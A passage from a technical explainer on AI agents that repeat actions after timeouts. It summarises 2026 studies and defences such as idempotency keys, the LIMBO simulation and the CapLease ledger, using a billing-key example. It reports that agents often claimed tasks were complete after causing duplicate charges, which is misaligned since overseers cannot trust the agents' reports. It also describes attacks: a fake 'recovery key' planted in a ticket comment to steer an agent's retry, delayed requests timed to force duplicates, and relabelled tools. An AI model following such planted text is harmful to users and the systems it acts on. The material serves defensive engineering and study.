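| Agent with a new, valid proof | Already used, request finished | Replace the billing key | 0 | Return the stored result |
| Agent with a new, valid proof | Already used, request in progress | Replace the billing key | 0 | Return a conflict error, so that the agent waits and asks again with the same key |
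| Agent with a new, valid proof | Already used | Replace the payroll key | 0 | Refuse, because the idempotency key belongs to another request |
| Agent with a new, valid proof | New | Replace the billing key | 0 | Refuse, because the agent has used up the grant |
| Agent with a new, valid proof | New | Replace the payroll key | 1 | Refuse, because the grant doesn't cover payroll, and leave the use available |
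| Anyone without a new, valid proof | Already used, request finished | Replace the billing key | 0 | Refuse without returning the stored result |
| Anyone without a new, valid proof | New | Replace the billing key | 1 | Refuse and leave the use available |

The key service needs all four fields, because changing any one of them can change the right response:

- **Sender:** If a request repeats a finished one exactly, the agent should receive the stored result, but someone with only a copied token should not.
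- **Idempotency key:** With no uses left, a request to replace the billing key should return the stored result if its idempotency key matches the first request's, but the service should refuse it if the key is new.
- **Content:** With one use left and a new idempotency key, the service should replace the billing key but not the payroll key.
- **Uses left:** If the agent sends a new idempotency key and asks for a new billing key, the service should make the change when one use remains and refuse when none does.

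The version number in the grant would also stop a second replacement, but the idempotency key is still needed. Without it, an agent that never received the first reply would learn only that the billing key had changed. It couldn't tell whether its own request or someone else's had changed it, and it still wouldn't have the new key to load into billing.

With this table, the key service doesn't have to determine why someone repeated a request. A repeat with the same idempotency key gets the stored result, whether it comes from an honest agent or from an attacker who controls the agent's program and can sign proofs. The service doesn't replace the billing key a second time, although the attacker could learn the new one if the stored result contains it. The table helps less when an honest agent has lost its idempotency key and sends a new one. The service correctly refuses to replace the billing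 key again, but the agent still lacks the new billing key it needs for step 5.

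## What agents do when they cannot tell whether an action happened

A retry is safe if the agent sends the same idempotency key each time and the service honours it. Many services don't accept these keys, so when one doesn't reply, the agent has to choose whether to check, wait, send the request again or ask a person. Li (2026) studied this choice in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using 25,930 test runs with LIMBO, a simulated company with deliberate service failures.

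### The LIMBO experiment

LIMBO simulates six services, which handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents perform twelve kinds of task, such as charging several customers for an invoice. In most runs, the simulator applies one of twelve faults to a particular write (a request that changes something).

| What the agent receives | What happened at the service | Fault types |
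|---|---|---|
| A timeout | Nothing; or the write took effect at once, after 90 seconds, or after 40 seconds to 2 hours | 4 |
| A timeout on a batch | The first half of the batch took effect | 1 |
| A server error (status code 500) | Nothing, or the write took effect | 2 |
| A success message | The write took effect twice, because the network delivered it twice | 1 |
| A clear refusal, such as a rate limit | Nothing | 4 |

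In each row for ambiguous errors, the agent gets the same reply whatever happened at the service, so it can't learn the outcome from the reply. After each run, a program counts the effects in the simulator's records. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

Li tested nine models from five providers in a minimal agent program, and also tested some of them in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The standard version of LIMBO has eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat, and only two of them accept an idempotency key.

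In the simplest case, where the service had acted but the network lost its reply, the six models that Li classes as frontier models caused a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked the service before trying again. Two weaker models caused a duplicate in 18%. But when the first request was still on its way, the frontier models caused a duplicate in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a write twice, there were duplicates in 74% of runs. The agent sees no error in that case, so only a key sent with the original request can help. These percentages are for runs in which the fault occurred, so they don't measure how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use.

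All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed write caused a duplicate. Almost all were using services whose listings lag behind their writes, and they waited for the documented lag but counted it from the error instead of from when the write took effect. For example, an email that left after 90 seconds and took another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder did not yet show up for an agent that checked after two minutes.

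Frontier models caused fewer duplicates on the one platform that offered no way to check whether a write had happened: 13%, compared with 28% to 31% for unprotected writes that they could look up. On that platform, they asked the simulated operator for help in 87% of runs. When they could search, they took an empty result to mean that it was safe to try again. The comparison overstates the benefit of asking for help, because LIMBO's operator can see what really happened and always answers truthfully, while a real engineer on duty might see only the same empty list.

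The agents' own reports were a poor guide to these failures. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in the main experiment. In 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain.

### Why checking first cannot guarantee a single effect

Li proves that no amount of checking solves the problem if a request can be delayed indefinitely. The delayed request in Ticket 17 can stop billing even if the agent checks before retrying. Suppose again that the key service checks neither idempotency keys nor the version it is replacing. The agent sends its request at 10:00, and the connection times out at 10:01. The network has either lost the request or will deliver it at 10:05.

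| Time | If the network lost the request | If the network delayed the request |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | The agent checks and finds version 7 | The agent checks and finds version 7 |
| 10:02 | It sends a second request and receives version 8 | It sends a second request and receives version 8 |
| 10:03 | It loads version 8, and billing works | It loads version 8, and billing works |
| 10:04 | It closes the ticket | It closes the ticket |
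| 10:05 | Nothing happens | The first request arrives, the key service creates version 9 and disables version 8, and billing stops |

The two columns are the same until 10:05. The agent checked before retrying and confirmed that billing worked. Its report was true when it closed the ticket.

The general argument applies to any rule that an agent might follow, provided that the rule depends only on what the agent can observe:

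1. Let *t*₀ be the time of the timeout. Suppose the rule always completes the task by *t*₀ + *T* if the network has lost the first request.
2. In that case only a second request can complete the task, so the rule must send one by *t*₀ + *T*.
3. Now suppose that the first request is still on its way and will take effect at *t*₀ + δ, where δ is greater than *T*.
4. Until then, the agent observes exactly what it would if the network had lost the request. The rule therefore sends a second request here too.
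5. The first request then takes effect as well, and the action happens twice.

Li states the condition as δ > *T* + λ, where λ is the time a change takes to become visible to someone checking the service. A more capable model has the same limitation, because the information it needs is not yet available anywhere it can check. It can avoid a duplicate by reporting the outcome as uncertain, but then it has not completed the task.

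If every request is known to take effect within a time Δ or not at all, the agent can wait until *t*₀ + Δ + λ and check once, and the result is conclusive. Few services publish such a limit, but an expiry time could supply one. If the key service checks the grant as it makes the change, a request whose grant expires at 10:05 can't replace the billing key at 10:06. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from checking only when the service accepts a request. A service that checks only then might accept the request at 10:04 and act on it at 10:10, and the agent can't recall it unless the service provides a way to do so.

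### Waiting compared with idempotency keys

Li measured how well waiting works by adding a program that held each repeated write for a set time and then checked the service. For writes that took effect late, the table shows the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once.

| Method | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average length of a run with the variable delay |
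|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every write accepts an idempotency key | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Waiting is the better method if the delay is short and known, but when delays vary widely, even an hour is sometimes too short. On ticket 17, the leaked billing key would also keep working during an hour's wait.

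Li's second proof shows that idempotency keys avoid the problem, since an agent that repeats a request with the same key until it gets an answer causes exactly one effect. When ticket 17's first request finally arrived at 10:05, the key service would recognise its idempotency key and leave version 8 in place. The proof assumes that the service keeps every key permanently and that an interrupted batch resumes where it stopped.

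To test this, Li changed the simulated services so that every write that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key. The only other change was to the tool descriptions, which mentioned the new option. Across four models, duplicates fell from 28% of runs with faults to 4%. They fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests, and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. Without special instructions, the agents attached keys in 98% of runs.

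The remaining duplicates came from agents that used keys inconsistently. Agents repeated a delayed write with its original key 432 times, and this never caused a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of these ended in a duplicate, since a key added later can't protect a request already sent. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, one by adding "-retry1" to the old key, and both caused duplicates.

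Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *UndoBench*, using different tasks and models. They let a service complete a change, dropped its reply, and had a program repeat the call. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, this produced duplicates in 58% of trials. When the server behind every task honoured idempotency keys, there were no duplicates, and the agents recovered in 97% of trials on tasks they could complete when no fault was introduced.

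Their other experiments show why Li's assumption about interrupted work matters. In four tasks where the fault interrupted a multi-part change, agents that used a separate idempotency key for each call never recovered. Ticket 17 could fail in the same way if the key service created version 8 and crashed before disabling version 7. An idempotency key would stop the service from creating version 9, but the leaked key would keep working unless the service also finished the interrupted change.

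### Model, agent program or service

LIMBO compares three ways a company could try to prevent duplicates: choosing a better model, improving the program that runs it, or changing the services it calls.

| Where to prevent duplicates | What worked | What it could not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Frontier models checked first and rarely repeated a write after a lost reply | Delayed requests and double delivery |
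| Agent program | Attaching keys automatically, where services accepted them | Double delivery to a service without keys |
| Service | Accepting a key on every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4% | Agents that omitted or changed the key |

Li also found that the model accounts for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates when an immediate check can reveal the outcome. When it can't, the model accounts for 8% and the service's rules for 81%. These shares partly reflect how Li built LIMBO, because services with more uniform rules would have left less for the rules to explain, so the comparison of the same services with and without keys is stronger evidence.

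The choice of agent program made almost no difference to duplicate rates, which were between 26% and 30% in all four programs in the standard version. Sah and colleagues likewise found that LangGraph performed about as well as calling tools directly. But when Li added a layer that repeated failed calls without reporting the failure to the model, as many software libraries do by default, the share of runs with exactly one effect per action fell from 72% to 50%.

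A safeguard against duplicate actions can make them more common. In one of Li's programs, a message told the model that the program would check before allowing any identical retry. With this message, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help after delayed requests in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The program's check was no better than the model's at detecting a delayed request.

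Instructions also matter, though less than keys. Each LIMBO task ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check can resolve, and from 58% to 71% for delayed requests. Users rarely write such a sentence, so the main results may understate the problem. However, the services are simulations, and Li added several analyses after registering the original plan, including the experiments with waiting and with keys on every write.

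### Justified retries and lucky ones

An agent that retries without good reason will sometimes be right by chance, and a test that looks only at the result will count this as a success. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, therefore score the decision separately from its outcome. Let *W* be the set of situations consistent with what the agent has observed and what it knows about the service. A retry is justified if

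the service guarantees that repeating the request with this key has no further effect, **or** for every *w* ∈ *W*, the first attempt has ended in *w* without any effect.

In each test, the agent sees a timeout and a search that finds nothing. It makes one decision, and a simulator runs that decision in each of the three situations that fit this evidence. The table shows how many times the action happens.

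| Decision | First attempt failed | First attempt still running | First attempt succeeded, but the search is out of date | Justified retry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Retry with another key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Leave the outcome unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 | Not a retry |

An unjustified retry gives the right result in the first situation, but the agent could not have known it was in that situation.

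Liu and colleagues collected 1,728 decisions on four software tasks, such as publishing a release. In the first study, the prompt stated the service's rules in full and gave the original key. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, then used that key in all 40 of their decisions each. The researchers next added a second key that offered no protection. Sol and Terra ignored it, but Luna's choices depended on what the prompt called it:

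| Description of the extra key | Luna used the original key | Unjustified retry | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

A test that counted only duplicates would give the first two rows the same score, although Luna finished the task far more often in the first. In the third row, playing out each of the 40 decisions in three situations gave 41 correct and completed outcomes, 11 of which were lucky.

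The second study had no key, so no retry was justified under the rule. Terra retried in 38 of 48 decisions when "retry" was the first option listed, and in 139 of 144 when it came later. GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference. Liu and colleagues don't treat these retries as violations, because the models weren't told in the prompt that the search could be out of date. The results still suggest that irrelevant details, such as the order of the options, may influence whether models repeat an action.

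The study with the extra key also suggests an attack that Liu and colleagues didn't test. Someone who can comment on ticket 17 could write "recovery key" followed by a made-up value, without needing a credential. An agent that behaved like Luna might use that value for its retry, and the key service would then treat the retry as a new action. However, only one of the three models, Luna, made this mistake, and all three ran with their reasoning turned off.

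### A wrapper that checks before retrying

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, move the decision from the model to a wrapper, a program around each tool call. It works as follows:

1. The wrapper sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the reply is clear, the wrapper returns it to the model.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly and checks whether the intended result exists.
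4. If the result exists, the wrapper reports success. If the check is inconclusive, it doesn't send the request again.
5. If the check finds that the result is missing, the wrapper sends the request once more with the same key.

The check has to cover the whole result. For ticket 17, it would have to confirm both that a new billing key exists and that the old one no longer works. A programmer has to write such a check for each kind of action.

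Mansoor and colleagues compared the wrapper with an ordinary agent in 300 runs, using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, two tasks and three levels of simulated faults. At the highest level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% on a customer activation task and from 76% to 20% on an invoice task. With 25 runs in each group, two of the six reductions they measured narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

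The comparison overstates the wrapper's advantage over a current agent, because the researchers told the ordinary agent to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. Li tested a version of the wrapper on agents that were free to check for themselves. It left Claude Opus 5.5's exactly-once success rate at 77% and raised a weaker Microsoft model's from 59% to 62%.

In a separate test, Mansoor and colleagues removed the retry, so the wrapper checked and reported failure if it couldn't confirm the result. Duplicates occurred in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for the ordinary agent. The test was small, but the result fits Li's proof, since retrying after a check that finds nothing is the step that fails when a request is late.

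The studies agree that a timeout doesn't mean an action failed, that checking helps when only the reply is missing, and that a stable key protects better than a check. They differ on how agents behave. GPT-5.6 Sol caused duplicates in 65% of LIMBO's runs with delayed requests, yet in a supporting test by Liu and colleagues it left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions. That test allowed one decision, whereas a LIMBO agent had a task to finish and could make up to 40 tool calls. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) reports that after 310 ambiguous replies, agents checked the affected item first in 63 cases, successfully retried first in 12, and did neither in 235. A company therefore can't predict its own agent's behavior from any one of these rates.

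### What honest repeats mean for security

These results make a repeated request a weak sign of an attack. Suppose the key service receives 10,000 requests a month, 1% of them time out after the service has acted, and agents resend half of those. The service then receives 50 legitimate repeats. If an attacker also replays one request that month and every repeat triggers an alarm, 50 of the 51 alarms will be false.

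Refusing old messages doesn't separate the two either, because the age limit has to allow for legitimate delays. The RFC Editor's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* describes such a limit for early data, which a client sends before an encrypted connection is fully set up. It suggests allowing for timing errors of about ten seconds for clients on the internet, and warns that an attacker could, in some settings, replay a message billions of times within the limit.

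An attacker can also get an honest client to repeat a request. In a mailing-list discussion of early data, Kaduk distinguishes a replay, where the attacker resends the bits observed on the network, from a retry, where the attacker induces the client to send the same content again under new encryption. Thomson warns in an IETF draft that automatic retries create the potential for a replay attack. In the draft's example, an attacker intercepts a connection and copies its early data to another server. If that server acts on the copy and the client then sends its request again, the request takes effect twice.

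In ticket 17, someone who could delay traffic between the agent and the key service could stop billing without having a token or being able to read the messages. They would hold the first request until the agent sent another, then let the first one through. A nonce check would not catch this, because neither request is a copy of the other. The agent's report might not help an investigator either, because agents in LIMBO often reported success after causing a duplicate.

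Some attackers may not need access to the network. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can only supply ordinary inputs, such as documents or tickets, and uses them to trigger errors that make an agent repeat its tool calls. They searched 6,549 agent projects for loops with no effective limit and confirmed 68 in 47 projects, fewer than 1% of the total. However, the search covered only loops visible in the source code. The study doesn't report any actual attacks.

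If the key service instead treated every repeat as hostile and cancelled the agent's credentials, anyone who could cause a timeout could deliberately lock the agent out, much as a lost reply does with single-use refresh tokens. Returning the stored result for a repeated idempotency key avoids both outcomes, as long as the agent keeps the same key and does not ask the engineer for a new authorization after the timeout.

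## Keeping a used authorization from being used again

If an agent asks for a new authorization after a timeout and receives a fresh token, its retry looks like a new request, and the service may perform the action again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) calls this semantic replay and proposes counting uses of the approval instead of uses of each token.

### One approval and two valid tokens

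Their example is a transfer of $500 that the user has confirmed once:

1. The issuer gives the agent a single-use token, *z*₁.
2. The agent presents *z*₁, and the transfer succeeds.
3. The network loses the reply.
4. The agent asks for authorization to make the same transfer.
5. The issuer has marked *z*₁ as spent but has no record linking it to the user's confirmation, so it issues a fresh token, *z*₂.
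6. The agent presents *z*₂, and the recipient gets another $500.

Each token worked only once, so a check for reused tokens finds nothing wrong, but the user's one confirmation led to two payments. Xu and colleagues define semantic replay, which doesn't require an attacker, as issuing, admitting or carrying out an authorization more often than its budget permits, even when every token is new.

Ticket 17 could fail in the same way if the key service counted the uses left on each grant, because a second token with its own grant would restart the count at one. The version number in the grant would still block a second replacement of the billing key, but a transfer usually has no such number.

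### What CapLease counts

CapLease, the system Xu and colleagues built, sits between the check that permits an action and the tool that performs it. It keeps its records in a ledger, a database that survives crashes. Each authorization has three parts:

α = (σ, *e*ᵤ, *b*).

The action identity σ combines the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects. The confirmation event *e*ᵤ is one authenticated approval of one displayed action, and the budget *b* is the number of permitted uses.

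| Part | $500 transfer | Ticket 17 |
|---|---|---|
| User | The account holder | The engineer on duty |
| Operation and arguments | Transfer $500 to the named recipient | Replace the key and disable the old one at once |
| Resource | The account | The billing key |
| Confirmation event | The user's one confirmation | The engineer's one approval |
| Permitted uses | 1 | 1 |

The ledger allows only one record for each pair (σ, *e*ᵤ). When the agent asks for *z*₂, the ledger finds the existing record and adds nothing to its budget. It stores the agent, session and task separately because they limit where the agent may use an authorization but don't create a new one. An agent therefore can't get a second transfer by restarting in a new session.

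A user who wants to send $500 twice can confirm twice, which creates two events and two records. The system must therefore correctly identify which answers belong to the same confirmation event. If it repeats a prompt because it didn't receive the first answer, it must count both answers as one event. If an agent instead sends the engineer a new question after a timeout, the answer creates a new event, and nothing in the ledger shows that the engineer meant to approve the same replacement.

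### Issued, prepared and committed

Each permitted use moves through three states, Issued → Prepared → Committed:

1. **Issue.** The ledger verifies that the confirmation covers the action, then creates the record or finds the existing one.
2. **Prepare.** Just before the call, the ledger changes one use from Issued to Prepared in an indivisible step. It also computes an idempotency key, *k* = H(ν ‖ *j* ‖ tool), where ν identifies the record and *j* the particular use.
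3. **Commit.** The agent's program calls the tool with *k*. The tool returns a receipt containing *k*, and the ledger checks it and marks the use as Committed.

The model doesn't have to invent or remember *k*, so it can't make up a new key for a retry. The table shows how the ledger handles the $500 transfer when something goes wrong.

| Event | What the ledger does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks again after a lost reply | Returns the existing record | No second use becomes available |
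| Two workers try to pay at once | Lets only one of them change the use to Prepared | The other worker can't start |
| The agent delegates the transfer | Reserves the use for the second agent under the same record | The two agents can't both pay |
| The user withdraws the approval | Cancels the use if it is still Issued | After preparation, the withdrawal comes too late |
| The program crashes after preparation | Keeps the use as Prepared and retries with the same *k* | A service that recognises *k* returns its first result |

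In a delegation, the second agent's authority may have a narrower scope, a smaller budget or an earlier expiry, but the action and the confirmation stay the same.

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested LangGraph 1.2.9, which can pause a run for a person's approval but doesn't check that approval and record its use in one indivisible step. Delivering one approval twice in sequence ran the action once. When 16 processes delivered the same approval at the same moment, the action ran 16 times, in all ten repetitions on each of two databases, because every process found the approval unused before any of them recorded its use.

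An approval can be reused until the approved step finishes running. If that step waits ten seconds for a model's answer, every process that delivers the approval in that time can repeat the action. Khan's optional fix claims the approval in the shared database before the step begins. It let one process through and refused the rest in all ten repetitions on both databases.

### Why the last bound needs the service's help

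For one authorization, let *N*issue be the number of uses the ledger makes available, *N*admit the number it allows to start, and *N*effect the number of times the action happens. CapLease aims to guarantee that

*N*effect ≤ *N*admit ≤ *N*issue ≤ *b*.

The ledger can enforce the two bounds on the right by itself. Keeping one record per confirmation limits how many uses the ledger issues, and the atomic change to Prepared limits how many can start.

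The bound on effects is different because the ledger and the payment service are separate systems and generally can't update their records in one transaction. Suppose the program crashes just after sending the transfer. The ledger shows the use as Prepared, whether or not the money has moved. If the program never retries, the transfer may never happen. Retrying is safe if the service honours *k*, but if the service ignores *k*, one admitted use can produce two transfers.

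Changing whether a program acts or records first does not help. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They interrupted each workflow between taking the action and saving the record, then let it recover.

| Order | What can go wrong | Failures in 96 workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Act, then record | The program repeats an action that has already happened | 90 (93.8%) |
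| Record, then act | The program skips an action that never happened | 93 (96.9%) |

These rates are high because the researchers placed every interruption in the vulnerable gap. They don't show how often crashes occur there.

Many services don't offer the protection that the last bound requires. Li suspects real services accept idempotency keys even less often than the simulated ones in LIMBO. The Model Context Protocol lets a server declare that a tool is safe to repeat, but the declaration is only advisory.

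### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, each ending in one of four kinds of uncertainty. They ran every combination three times, for 10,152 runs. The agents made an equivalent request again in 4,036 runs, or 39.8%.

| Source of uncertainty | Runs with an equivalent repeat request |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
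| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%, so the behaviour is not limited to one developer's models. But every run contained a failure, and the table counts requests, not duplicate payments. In LIMBO, frontier models usually checked first and rarely caused a duplicate after a lost reply. The 58% figure therefore measures how often an authorization system has to handle a repeat after a lost acknowledgement, and is a poor estimate of how often users would pay twice.

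An issuer that recorded only spent tokens rejected every attempt to reuse *z*₁ but issued a new token for all 4,036 repeat requests. This behavior follows from its design, so the useful finding is how often the agents made repeat requests.

### Checking authority and counting uses

Several existing defences control whether an agent may act at all. Progent enforces programmable rules about an agent's privileges. PACT checks the origin and authority of each argument, and AIRGuard checks authority just before the agent acts. Xu and colleagues compared these defences with single-use grants and with their own designs in 282 workflows. The table shows how often each kind of misuse succeeded.

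| Control | Action without authority | Arguments changed after approval | Fresh token for a used approval | Second use of the same token or grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Progent | 11.0% | 17.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PACT | 1.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| AIRGuard | 1.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Single-use grants | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Use counting alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
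| Authority check with CapLease | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Server ledger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Progent, PACT and AIRGuard fail completely in the last two columns because they weren't designed to count uses. They stop most unauthorized actions, which a system that only counts uses cannot do. Such a system would allow an unauthorized agent's first payment and refuse the second.

The result for single-use grants depends on how new grants are issued. The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol normally requires the user's passkey to sign each new grant, but when Xu and colleagues tested it, a repeat request received a new grant under the earlier confirmation. A company that required a signature for each grant would be exposed only if the user signed again, for example because the agent reported that the first payment had failed.

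The server ledger in the last row uses the same records and state changes as CapLease. CapLease gives the agent's program a signed copy of the authorization's terms, while the server ledger keeps the terms and gives out only a reference to them. Xu and colleagues tested both designs on all 282 actions, with repeat requests, stolen authorizations, changed delegations, revocations and crashes. They also ran 28,200 races between a revocation and an attempt to prepare, and neither design failed any of the tests.

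Arguably the most useful finding in the paper is that the plain ledger did as well as CapLease. The protection therefore comes from the lasting record, not from a new kind of token, so a company could add such a record to its existing authorization server. CapLease's signed copy mainly helps when separate components need to inspect the terms.

Xu and colleagues also killed and restarted the software 12,000 times, covering twelve points in the process. No spent authorization became usable again, and no authorization started more often than its budget allowed. No effects were duplicated as long as the service honoured the idempotency key. When they tested a service that ignored the key, a crash between the effect and its receipt produced duplicates.

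In tests with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, all 1,128 legitimate authorizations could use their full budgets, so the system did not pass the earlier tests by refusing everything.

### When the trusted labels are wrong

The combined system relies on labels that record what each tool does and where each instruction came from. With correct labels, none of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action. Xu and colleagues then introduced one kind of error at a time.

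| Error | Unsafe actions in 9,584 cases |
|---|---|
| A tool that changes something has the label "read-only" | 9,302 (97.1%) |
| Outside text has the label of a user's instruction | 9,020 (94.1%) |
| The organization's policy is missing | 141 (1.5%) |

With the first two errors, the authority check approves almost everything, and the ledger correctly counts uses of approvals that should not have been granted. The third figure is much smaller, presumably because few cases depended on the organization's policy.

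Signing the labels prevents someone from changing them later. In a test with 27 high-risk tools, a system with signed descriptions rejected every attempt to relabel a tool as harmless, while one with unsigned labels accepted them all. A signature cannot correct a label that its author got wrong, so for ticket 17, someone still has to classify key replacement as an operation that changes something and mark a comment in the ticket as outside text.

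### Restored checkpoints

Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state, so that a person can rewind a run or resume it after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint brings back what the agent held and remembered when it was saved, but does not undo anything the agent has since done in the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this lets a used authorization take effect again.

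Suppose an agent receives a single-use token, uses it, and then returns to a checkpoint saved after it received the token but before it used it. The agent's state again contains the token, with no record that it was used. A service that checks only the token's signature will accept it again, possibly for a different target than the approver intended.

The other problem arises even if the service checks for duplicates. The common advice to make calls safe to retry assumes that the second call will match the first. A restored model writes its request again, and the new version can differ slightly. This can happen even with sampling randomness set to zero, because rounding in graphics processors can change the output between runs. If the model also writes the reference number the service uses to detect duplicates, the new request may carry a new number.

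Zheng and colleagues tested both problems using the coding agent Claude Code, running Qwen3-32B, against simulated outside services. The agent repeated its action in all 10 runs where a checkpoint was restored afterward, and in none of the 10 runs without a restore. In the token test, the service accepted both attempts to reuse a spent token when it checked only the signature, but rejected every attempt when it kept its own record of spent tokens.

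The samples are small and come from one model in one program, so the 10 out of 10 result is not a general failure rate. The token result needs less statistical support because a service that keeps no record of used tokens cannot tell a used token from an unused one.

A record of spent tokens would not have prevented the repeated transfers. The simulated bank already recorded reference numbers, but the model chose them. CapLease could detect a repeated transfer only if its action identity included the amount and the recipient but not the reference number.

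Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated or stale actions in 12 agent frameworks and coding tools. They counted at least 45 issues, from one in OpenHands to eight or more in LangGraph, and found that none of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The counts are not failure rates, since widely used projects attract more reports. Some of the issues are only loosely related, such as one in Cursor about an undo that reverted other agents' work. Google warns in its documentation for the Agent Development Kit that rewinding cannot undo outside effects.

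A restore can also affect the server that records which authorizations have been used. Zheng and colleagues cite a user's report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets and issues tokens. Someone used a single-use token to create a snapshot of Vault's database. After a restore from that snapshot, the token reappeared, and nobody could revoke it. Xu and colleagues assume that nobody rolls back their ledger, so their guarantees would not cover such a restore. A company that restores its authorization server from last night's backup may therefore allow approvals used today to be used again.

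Wu and colleagues looked for these failures more broadly by restoring checkpoints in 1,735 runs on five agent systems. In 40 runs (2.3%), the agent lost its record of an outside effect that had persisted. The rate was low mainly because few of the test tasks had lasting effects on outside services. The harm can go beyond repeated actions. In one of their examples, an agent requests a new cloud credential and fails before recording it. After the restore, it requests another and manages only that one, leaving the first active and untracked.

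*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered a way to roll an agent back. It argues that a rollback should be subject to the same limits on authority as any other change to the agent.

### Replay the result or start a new branch

The defence that Zheng and colleagues propose, also called ACRFence, would keep a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log and choose one of three responses:

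- If the call has the same meaning as an earlier one, return the earlier result without acting again.
- If the call differs in substance, such as the recipient, block it and require an explicit decision to start a new branch of work.
- If the call relies on a spent credential, tell the agent before it tries.

The option to branch is important because people often rewind an agent to make it do something different. However, Zheng and colleagues did not build or evaluate ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misclassify calls or be deliberately deceived. A wrong match would suppress a new payment, and a missed match would repeat an old one.

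*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) states a stricter rule that needs no language model. A restored agent counts as a new generation, even if its code is identical to the old one's, and needs a new authorization decision. It does not get back the money that earlier generations spent or the approvals they used. Likewise, if an agent with a budget of 100 units splits in two, the copies have to share what is left of it.

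The prototype made the expected decision in all 64 replayed test cases and survived 16 simulated crashes. It assumed each caller's identity was known, so a real system would have to establish that separately. Like CapLease, the rule depends on a record that cannot be rolled back.

### What the record costs

Writing to the ledger takes little time. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the full sequence from Issued to Committed averaged 0.92 milliseconds, and eight workers together completed 4,650 operations per second. Distance can add more delay than the computation. In one of Khan's tests, a single database query over a long-distance link took about 450 milliseconds.

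*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examines an early version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which an agent pays with a signed authorization called a mandate. That version did not require services to refuse a mandate they had already accepted. The researchers added a shared record of used nonces, which stopped every replay they tested and took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 simulated transactions per second. The storage needed depends on what the record identifies. Like other nonce lists with a time window, this one doesn't grow with the total number of past payments.

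That record detects a repeated mandate but not a second mandate for the same purchase. A ledger of approvals has to detect both, so it must keep each entry for as long as anyone could present the confirmation again. Every protected action also depends on the ledger. If it is unavailable, the company has to stop those actions or let them proceed without counting uses of each approval.

Deciding which calls count as the same is harder than storing them. Xu and colleagues wrote rules for 27 high-risk tools and tested them on 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects. The rules reduced the share of equivalent calls that went unmatched from 13.9% to 0.9% and matched none of the pairs with different effects. CapLease refuses ambiguous calls. Somebody has to write and maintain such rules for each tool.

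Simpler rules for computing the key fail in predictable ways. Mansoor and colleagues compute an idempotency key from the agent, the type of action, its content and a time bucket (a fixed clock interval). With ten-minute buckets, a retry sent 30 seconds after the first attempt has a 5% chance of falling into the next bucket and getting a new key. If a user deliberately makes two identical payments within one bucket, both get the same key, so the service carries out only the first. The key also changes if a second agent takes over the retry.

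*Agent-First Tool API*, by Pan and Hou, describes business tools that return an earlier call's result if a new call has the same key. They do this for 24 hours by default. If an agent paid someone $500 in the morning and tried to pay the same person another $500 that afternoon, the tool could return the morning's receipt. This is worse than an open refusal, because the agent would report a payment that never took place.

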